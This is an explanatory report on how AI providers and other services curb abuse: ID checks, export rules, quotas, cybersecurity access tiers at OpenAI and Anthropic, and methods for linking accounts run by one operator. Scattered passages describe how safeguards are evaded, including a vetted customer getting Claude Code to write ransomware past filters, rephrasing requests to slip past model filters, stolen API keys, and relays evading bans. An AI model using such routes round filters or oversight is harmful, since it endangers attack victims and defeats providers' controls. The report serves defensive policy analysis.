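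Punktum dk, which now runs the registry, checks Danes through MitID, the national electronic login, and looks them up in the population or business register. This is much better evidence than a photograph of a card because it relies on the state's own records. Punktum dk assesses the risk of foreign customers and requires documents only from those who seem risky. It applied the checks to existing domains as well as new ones and shut down domains whose owners could not or would not identify themselves, which helps explain why the number fell so quickly.

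A fall of 85 percent in four months is hard to attribute to chance, but this was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and DIFO, which commissioned the counts, had an interest in the result. The scammers may have moved to other domain endings. DIFO counted only .dk shops, so we can't tell from its figures how many did. The percentages imply roughly 46,000 web shops both before and after the first round of checks, so there's no sign that honest shopkeepers left in large numbers.

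China's experience with .cn is less encouraging. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research showing that spammers switched to other endings after the Chinese registry tightened its requirements and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Both changes were part of the same crackdown, so it is hard to tell how much the stricter requirements contributed. Registrants must still verify their identity to get a .cn name, yet ICANN counts .cn among the most abused endings. ICANN concludes from the contrast with Denmark that results depend on how well a registry carries out the checks and on the wider system around it.

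Identity checks would probably have a smaller effect on coding agents than they had in Denmark. A phisher whose domains last a few hours needs hundreds of them and must pass a check for each one. Someone breaking into networks may need only one working account for a few weeks, and can afford to spend far more on a stolen identity for it. The checks should therefore work best against operators who open accounts in bulk.

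### Who has to show identification

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. It may ask when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during what it calls routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic describes these situations as "a few use cases" but does not list them. The current instructions cover organizations as well as individuals, while an apparently earlier version covered only individuals.

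A new privacy policy followed on July 8. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the company may ask those customers to confirm their age or identity. This includes people who use Claude Code through one of these plans. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described the change more narrowly in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). He said it affected a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. His account doesn't quite match the help page, which also mentions access to capabilities and routine checks.

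The July changes exclude Team and Enterprise plans and the Developer Platform, where customers buy API access. The exclusion determines which privacy terms apply to these customers' data, not whether Anthropic checks who they are. The instructions for organizations show that Anthropic does verify some businesses, but it has not published which ones or how often. When customers buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company is generally responsible for any identity check at sign-up.

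Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves before using some of its more advanced models through the API. An individual must provide a government ID for the organization, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to verify many organizations with one ID, though an ID reveals little about the organization itself. OpenAI also uses identity checks before giving customers access to cybersecurity capabilities.

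A dispute in October 2026 showed how much customers may infer from an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying Claude Code subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its service. The subscriber submitted a Russian passport and immediately lost access, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). People in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

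Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens, and one affected user received a message citing many signals of policy violations. Anthropic may have asked for identification because it already suspected these accounts. But if a passport did count against its holder, the company was using nationality in place of evidence of intent, and the subscriber in New Zealand had no way to know that.

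### What the law requires

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require AI services to identify their users. China's 2023 rules on synthetic content do require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number. US sanctions law gives American companies a reason to screen customers' names, but it does not require them to check passports. The most similar Western rules cover cloud computing, domain names and chips.

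The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require companies that rent out computing infrastructure to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses. The company would have to verify the identity of the customer and any owner of 25 percent or more before opening the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. The company would also need a plan for customers it could not verify, such as restricting or closely monitoring their accounts in the meantime.

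The proposal exempted Americans, but to identify foreign customers, a company would in practice have had to ask every customer for some information. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and it appears never to have become final.

Even a final rule might not have covered most coding agents. The rule concerned services that let customers run software they choose. An agent that runs code on the provider's machines might qualify, but one that only sends commands to the customer's laptop looks less like rented infrastructure.

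Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, is in force but applies to domain names. It requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including each registrant's name, email address and telephone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. Nosyk and colleagues describe the duty as verifying at least one means of contact, which is a much lighter check than asking for a passport and a selfie. Member states can go further. In Denmark, Punktum dk's *Implementation of NIS2* lets registrars choose whether they or the registry will check a registrant's identity and contact information. OpenSRS, a domain wholesaler, describes three routes for a .dk registration: no check, an email check, or a check of both data and ID.

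The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 depends on where customers are headquartered. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, introduced it to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

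A data center operator therefore has good reason to trace who owns its corporate customers, as a bank would, but much less reason to learn which employee is using the service. A small hacking group renting a coding agent would fall far below the threshold.

The US government came closest to forcing providers to identify their customers on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Techzine, a technology news site, attributed this to the lack of any immediate way to verify users' identities.

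Anthropic had been checking IDs for about two months by then, but only for some users. The documents it accepted would not have solved the problem either, because an ordinary US driver's license does not show whether its holder is a citizen. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline published by DeepLearning.AI, attributes the agreement to new safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and mentions no requirement to identify users.

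## Limits and access tiers that follow trust

A provider can let new customers in but block some of their requests, much as Anthropic did with everyone when Fable 5 returned. It can then lift the restrictions as it gathers evidence about each customer. Cloud hosts and payment processors have worked this way for years, because they know little about a new customer in the first week and can lose a lot of money in that time.

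### Quotas and reserves

A cloud host usually bills customers after they have used its machines, so it is in effect lending to strangers. Someone with a stolen card could rent hundreds of servers on a Friday, mine cryptocurrency all weekend and never pay. Free trials cap this loss. Google Cloud's trial, for example, has long come with $300 of credit that expires after 90 days, and trial customers can't attach graphics chips (GPUs) or ask for higher limits.

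Paying customers have quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account can run at once. On AWS, a new account's quota for the most powerful GPU servers is often zero, and the customer has to request an increase. Quotas ration scarce chips and cap the bill a fraudulent customer can leave unpaid. If an account can run ten servers at $4 an hour and the host spots the fraud within three days, the host loses at most $2,880. Quotas also limit harm to outsiders, such as the amount of attack traffic an account can send. The budget alerts that customers set for themselves are much weaker, because they typically send an email and leave the machines running.

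A cardholder whose goods never arrive can usually dispute the charge for about four months, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the payment processor or the acquirer has to pay. Processors therefore often make new merchants wait a week or two for their first payout. For riskier merchants, they may also keep a rolling reserve, perhaps 10 percent of each sale, and release it six months later. If a merchant sells $50,000 of goods a month, this reserve levels off at $30,000. A merchant who then vanishes owing $45,000 in refunds costs the processor $15,000. Processors may relax these terms once a merchant has a record of few disputes.

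Coding agent providers can copy the quota, but not really the reserve. A reserve works because the loss is a sum of money and the payment processor already holds some of the merchant's revenue. An AI provider holds at most some prepaid credit, which may have come from a stolen card and wouldn't compensate a hospital for stolen patient records.

A usage limit on new accounts caps unpaid bills and roughly limits how many organizations an attacker can reach before somebody notices. It protects the first victim much less if the attacker is as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliates. Attackers who use stolen API keys, like the French-speaking hacktivist, also get whatever limits the real customers have earned.

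Providers limit the type of work as well as the amount. An access tier is a level of capability or volume open only to customers who have passed certain checks. A customer who wants a higher tier may face a step-up check, a stronger identity check that the provider requires only when risk appears or someone asks for more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built tiers for security work.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

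OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that its automated monitors might interfere with legitimate security work, and offered verified users a way to avoid that interference. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.

In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyze compiled programs without their source code.

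OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. It has two tiers above the standard access that every customer gets. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as sorting vulnerability reports, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red covers authorized security assessments, in which testers attack a system with permission, and controlled research into new flaws.

The tier also determines which models become more permissive. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

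Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key. For companies, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability internally, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last factor concerns usefulness more than honesty, so OpenAI could presumably reject a trustworthy applicant for being too little known.

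A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. It signs login requests from the genuine website using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake login page can capture a password or a texted code, but nothing reusable from the key. OpenAI does not accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager. The hardware key requirement was originally due to start on September 1, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, but OpenAI's help page gives existing members until October 1. Members who miss the deadline drop back to standard access.

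Approval leaves many restrictions in place. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. The reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and someone using Codex through a ChatGPT login must also switch them on. Even Red customers may get refusals. Approval doesn't include zero data retention.

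### Anthropic's program and the Fable and Mythos split

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. They received access through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the world's most important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in June. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the filters on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals.

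Anthropic then released the stronger model for general use on June 9 as Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary programmers from using it to hack infrastructure, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, remained available only to vetted organizations. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

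This split seems to reduce performance only slightly for customers outside security. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

But the boundary between Fable and Mythos is only as strong as Fable's filters. A customer who gets a forbidden request past them, perhaps by rephrasing it, has help from the same model that vetted defenders use. GPU quotas don't have this weakness, because rephrasing a request can't get anyone past them. OpenAI's specialized cyber models have a firmer boundary because customers without approval can't use them at all, but its most capable general models still depend on filters.

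In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing and the older verification program into one program with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include Mythos.

**Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, even on the Pro plan. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants prove their identity and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In about six months, access to Mythos expanded from about 50 chosen organizations to anyone who can pass an ID check and convincingly describe their job, although only for defensive work.

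**Red Team Access** adds penetration testing, exploit development and the building of offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, and they need stronger evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with one independent sign of its standing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs:

- a business registration at least a year old;
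- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Nobody seems to have demanded evidence like this from the data extortionist or the Chinese espionage group. It would show that a firm does real testing, but not that the hospital its agent is scanning today is a client. A firm also needs a second approval before it can use the program for clients' work. Anthropic reviews each such service, but the published requirements don't include a contract for every test.

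OpenAI's rules for such firms are less clear. OpenAI permits work on systems that a customer has explicit permission to test, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". The company directs organizations with outward-facing work to a separate partner program.

**Specialized Access** is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and flight systems. A company does not qualify just by running a power grid. Anthropic and the US government vet each applicant together, and existing Glasswing members are moving into this tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

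Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that ransomware development and command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct hacked machines, would stay blocked. The current list of prohibited examples includes neither. Anthropic may now allow some of this in the higher tiers because red teams imitate criminals' methods, but the list isn't exhaustive.

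The table compares the five tiers as of early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work unlocked | What the company checks | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage | ID or business registration; intended use | Hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized security assessments, vulnerability research | Separate eligibility review | Single sign-on; approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API |
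| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability validation | ID or business registration; description of work | Multi-factor login; API keys that expire within seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of a real testing team or firm | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks |
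| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing of critical infrastructure | Authority to test such systems; joint review with US government | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and malware protection |

### What verification adds

The argument for these programs is that a filter has to treat the hospital's tester and the extortionist alike if they send the same request. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security researcher, recounts in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that a filter stopped Opus 5.5 in the middle of a Claude Code session that September and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over, although he had no offensive purpose. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a customer can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

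Van de Meer showed his ID, described his work and pointed Anthropic to his blog and public profiles. Anthropic approved him. He thinks the restriction is right in principle and would have worried more without it.

Some evidence also suggests that the access is useful. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by Claims Journal. Some partners would have found part of these with weaker models or by hand, so the figure overstates what the special access added. It also doesn't measure how often vetted customers misused their access.

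The main weakness is that a customer's intentions can differ from what they wrote on the form. The clearest example is Helton, who passed Anthropic's review and then got Claude Code to produce ransomware. The remaining filters mattered more than the review in that attempt, and they failed to stop it.

Verification also makes an account more valuable to a thief. Someone who takes over a Red Team account gets a model with fewer safeguards and can use it under a legitimate customer's name. This is why so many of the requirements concern the customer's own security. A hardware key protects the login with what the FIDO Alliance calls "something no phishing email can steal", but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or malware on a computer where the customer has already logged in.

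Short-lived API keys address a different kind of theft. If the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks had expired after seven days, they would have had to steal another, though that may be easy for an attacker who is still inside the network. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15 and already requires customers in the higher tiers to turn them off. If an organization on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its tier's seat limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic takes the customer's word for other controls, such as background checks.

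Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious customer can try to steer it. Anthropic avoids much of this risk by running Mythos inside a scanning product, Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos to turn one of those flaws into an attack. But a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to attackers, particularly if they can scan widely used open-source code or code they have stolen. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns but doesn't explain how it checks ownership.

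### Who gets approved

OpenAI's target in April was "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, and Anthropic has given approximate totals for Glasswing. But neither company appears to have published how many people applied to its verification program, how many it rejected, or how many approved customers it later removed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate the review's false positive rate.

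Anecdotes suggest approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But people with a blog and a public record probably get approved most easily, and they are also the most likely to write about it. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target, which the company blames on high demand.

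Independent researchers can get only the lower tier from either company. When Van de Meer applied, Anthropic's program had a single level that covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. An individual applying today can get only Defense Access, which is open to bug bounty hunters but reserves penetration testing and exploit development for organizations. Two researchers who set up a firm would still need a registration at least a year old and evidence of paid work, unless the firm had something like a CVE credit in its name. Certifications such as OSCP, whose course and exam cost well over $1,000, are a much bigger expense relative to income in Lagos than in London.

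Location also affects access directly. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and doesn't list the excluded ones on its help page. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organization's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they penalize honest researchers for what their governments might do.

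Glasswing's membership gives some idea of the result. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times list of partner countries that includes much of Western Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. The list, which may be incomplete, has no countries in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad.

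Approved customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 frustrated Anthropic's cybersecurity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after fixing a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee readmission. OpenAI doesn't say what the issue was, but the removals suggest that the process may have been approving applicants it shouldn't have.

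The companies offer only limited ways to challenge a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and approved customers can report blocks they consider mistaken. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI promised "objective criteria" in April, but a rejected researcher can't tell which criterion they failed.

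These decisions also affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders get it. A small testing firm that would eventually get Red Team approval may still lose work to an approved rival while it waits.

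## Finding accounts run by the same operator

Quotas and access tiers apply to each account separately, so an operator with a thousand accounts gets a thousand times the quota. The operator can also split an attack among those accounts, and reviewing them individually may miss it. The provider first has to identify account clusters, which are sets of accounts it believes one operator runs.

### One operator, 130,000 accounts

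The operators of a campaign known as PurpleUrchin mined cryptocurrency on free accounts at GitHub, Heroku and other services that run customers' code. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how the security firm Sysdig uncovered it. Each free GitHub account came with 2,000 minutes of computing a month and, Sysdig estimated, cost GitHub $15 a month. Earning $137 would have taken several thousand accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing, so the scheme made sense only because the operators weren't paying for the computing. They also needed many accounts to make it worthwhile, and a $15 loss on any one of them is too small to justify an hour of an investigator's time.

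Sysdig found more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 at a smaller service called Buddy, but the true number was far higher. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 130,000 accounts across several services, including 100,723 on Heroku, in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. At the campaign's peak in November 2022, the operators were opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Unit 42 had more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operators' own software, so it could count accounts that would have been hard to link without that data.

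The GitHub accounts ran programs that one publisher had posted on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and a script wrote their job files from a shared template. Many of the early usernames combined "web", "linux" and "app" with long runs of 8s and 4s. The operators later switched to random names, but a template still produced the files. They also connected through VPN servers around the world, which hid their real network addresses. Morin notes that this made the accounts harder to link.

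### How linking works

To find accounts run by the same operator, a provider can look for things the accounts share. At sign-up and login, it can record the network address, the time, and details of the device, such as a browser cookie or an unusual combination of screen size, fonts and settings. A payment processor can supply a code that stays the same for each card, so the provider can recognize the card without storing its number. Once the agent starts work, the provider can also look for accounts that are active at the same times or send prompts built from the same template. Software can detect a shared template by removing names and numbers from the prompts and comparing the remaining text, so random names alone wouldn't hide a match.

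Some of these matches are much better evidence than others. Four accounts with the same payment card probably have some real connection, but 5,000 accounts on the same office network may only have an employer in common. One simple method therefore gives more weight to rarer attributes:

1. Connect each account to its attributes, such as a card, a device or a network address.
2. Give each attribute a weight of log10(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the total number of accounts and *n* is the number that have the attribute.
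3. For each pair of accounts, add up the weights of the attributes they share.
4. Link the pair if the total passes a threshold.
5. Treat all accounts connected by a chain of links as one cluster.

The table shows some weights for an imaginary service with a million accounts.

| Shared attribute | Accounts sharing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 4 | 5.4 |
| Device | 12 | 4.9 |
| Prompt template | 300 | 3.5 |
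| Office network | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| Browser version | 200,000 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 5, the software links two accounts that share the card, but not two that share only the office network. Linking accounts by network alone could produce many false matches, because 5,000 accounts form about 12.5 million pairs. Two accounts that share both the office network and the prompt template score 5.8, so the software links them.

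If four accounts in a million have a certain card, the chance that a randomly chosen account has it is one in 250,000, and the card's weight is the base-10 logarithm of 250,000, or 5.4. Adding weights is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the attributes are independent, and they often aren't. Two accounts on the same device will usually share a browser version too, so the shared browser is almost no extra evidence, yet adding its 0.7 to the device's 4.9 would put the total over the threshold. Similarly, if the 300 accounts with the same template all belong to developers at one bank, the template and the office network are largely the same evidence. The provider can count only the stronger of two related attributes, or set the weights from past cases where it knows who ran the accounts.

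Another problem is that an attribute's weight falls as the operator adds accounts that share it. A card used by 5,000 accounts gets a weight of only 2.3, the same as the office network, although the card is far more suspicious. The provider therefore needs a separate rule for attributes shared by unusually many accounts for their type.

Chains of links help find an operator who changes one thing at a time. Suppose account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device and a template with C. The software puts all three in one cluster, even though A and C have nothing in common. But a single misleading link can merge two honest groups. If a freelancer uses the same laptop and card on accounts for two clients, the software might put both companies in one cluster.

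### What Facebook found

The best published evidence on linking accounts comes from social networks, where companies have fought fake accounts for much longer. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find accounts doing the same thing at about the same time. They reasoned that attackers have a limited number of machines and often serve customers with deadlines, so the attackers' accounts tend to share network addresses or targets and to act in bursts.

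SynchroTrap matches two actions if they involve the same object, such as a network address or a Facebook page, and happen within a set period, such as an hour. It divides the number of matches between two accounts by the number of distinct actions they took. Suppose two accounts each log in ten times in a week from one address, and eight of those logins match. Counting each matching pair once, they have 12 distinct logins, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs above a chosen threshold and groups accounts connected by those links. It doesn't weight attributes by rarity. Facebook discarded small clusters after its security team found that almost every account in clusters of more than 200 was malicious.

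In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns that used more than two million accounts. Facebook's specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99 percent were malicious for each of the five activities it covered, such as liking pages and uploading photos. Facebook's existing systems had missed most of these accounts. But the high precision depended partly on a minimum group size, so SynchroTrap would have missed an operator with 50 accounts.

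An attacker can also try to avoid detection by spreading actions over more addresses and more time. Cao and colleagues prove that there is a maximum number of accounts that can use one address without being detected, but with a week of data and a matching period of one hour, that maximum is about 10^49, which is too high to be of much practical use. The real restraints on attackers are the cost of extra addresses and the slower pace of their campaigns.

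Many of the linked accounts belonged to innocent people. Of the accounts that specialists reviewed in campaigns to spread rogue apps, only 28.6 percent were fake, and attackers had taken over another 64.3 percent using malware or by tricking their owners. Facebook gave the accounts that SynchroTrap found a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, and canceled the coordinated actions rather than simply deleting the accounts. Some accounts passed the challenge and resumed their activity, and in each activity SynchroTrap caught between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts twice.

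Facebook later built a system to detect abusive accounts that look legitimate when examined alone. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, trained a model to judge an account using more than 20,000 features drawn from its friends, groups, devices and other accounts registered at the same network address. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

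The researchers deliberately left out features of the account itself. In an earlier experiment, a spam model had learned to rely on whether a user posted links, and it flagged almost everyone who did.

Deep Entity Classification was tested on 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, half of them abusive. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of flagged accounts were abusive, the model found half of the abusive accounts. A model that looked only at each account's own behavior couldn't reach 95 percent precision at any threshold. High precision was easier to achieve in this test because abusive accounts made up a much larger share than they do on Facebook itself. But when reviewers checked the system's live decisions over a month, precision never fell below 97 percent.

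Xu and colleagues estimate that 5.2 percent of Facebook accounts would have been abusive without the system, compared with 3.8 percent with it, a reduction of 27 percent. The estimated reduction may be a little high, since other systems might eventually have caught some of the same accounts. The researchers saw no sign that month that attackers were adapting, whereas attackers had adapted to some earlier systems within hours.

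Deep Entity Classification probably wouldn't work as well for coding agents, because it is less effective on accounts with few connections. Users of a coding agent don't add each other as friends, so the provider may be able to link an account only to a device, a card, a network and perhaps an employer.

### A bad customer's other domains

A domain registrar has to act only against the domain reported for abuse, so an attacker with a hundred phishing domains can lose one and keep using the other 99 until somebody reports them. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that develops policy for endings such as .com, is trying to change this.

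GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (August 2026) proposes that a registrar with actionable evidence against one domain would have to investigate associated domains. These could be in the same account, have similar names, or share infrastructure such as nameservers, the computers that direct visitors to a site. The registrar would have to act promptly, but the proposal sets no fixed deadline. Domains hijacked from legitimate owners would not trigger a check.

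Under the proposal, the registrar would have to investigate whether associated domains were also being used for abuse, because association alone wouldn't prove it. GNSO also warns against assuming that domains with something in common have the same owner. Shared contact details are particularly likely to mislead when they come from a reseller or privacy service, which can put the same details on domains that belong to unrelated customers. The duty also covers only the registrar's own customers, so an attacker who spreads domains across ten registrars would lose only some of them.

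An ICANN study published on October 6, 2026 gives some idea of how often registrars might find related domains. The researchers took newly registered domains that appeared on blocklists during one week in September 2025, about 4,000 a day, and searched public data for others registered or activated alongside them. They found at least one associated domain for 56.4 percent, according to OSIR's *ICANN* (2026). The most productive method, which covered 32.6 percent of the sample, looked for domains that shared the blocklisted domain's registrar and nameservers and were created within hours of it.

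These percentages don't show how many of the associated domains were malicious. Registrars might find more, though, because they can see account and payment data that isn't public.

The registrar OSIR correctly points out that the study's signals look a lot like ordinary automation. A company launching a product in 30 countries, for example, may well register 30 similar names within a few seconds. OSIR has an interest in making this point because it markets itself to customers who use AI.

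The rules are not yet in force. Commenters broadly supported the proposal but asked for protection against action based on weak associations, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. On October 26, ICANN's committee of government representatives called for the rules to take effect before a new round of domain endings goes live, the German newsletter Domain Brief reported in *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The GNSO's council and then ICANN's board must approve a final version.

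### Three campaigns to copy Claude

The largest set of linked accounts that Anthropic has described belonged to customers apparently trying to copy Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

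That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. But usage varied widely. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account. The table shows what Anthropic says exposed each campaign.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
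| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts were the easiest to recognize as a group. Their synchronized traffic suggested that software was spreading one large job across them. Moonshot used several types of accounts and reached Claude by several routes, which made the coordination harder to detect.

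Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch would have been weak evidence by itself.

The prompts also helped link the accounts. In one that Anthropic reconstructed, the customer asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

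The laboratories reached Claude through relays, services that resell access through accounts they control. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The relay also mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. Linking the accounts can show that one relay controls them all, but not which customer sent a particular request. The provider has to examine the requests themselves to find that out.

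After the campaigns, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It also tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the types that operators had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain how its tools weigh the evidence or how often they mistakenly link honest customers.

Outsiders can't check the accusations from Anthropic's report, which includes no account records or network addresses. Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution and that industry partners saw the same actors in some cases. But it competes with the three laboratories and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Shared payments and timing can establish that thousands of accounts were working together, but not who controlled them.

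### Where linking breaks

Network addresses often don't show who controls an account. An office, a university or a mobile phone company can put thousands of people behind one address, and Cao and colleagues found a few addresses that more than 100,000 people used to log in to Facebook in a day. Rarity weights only partly solve this. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, so an address shared by 100,000 of them would get a weight of about 3.8, which is higher than the office network's weight in the earlier example. A threshold that works for a small service can therefore link far too many accounts on a large one.

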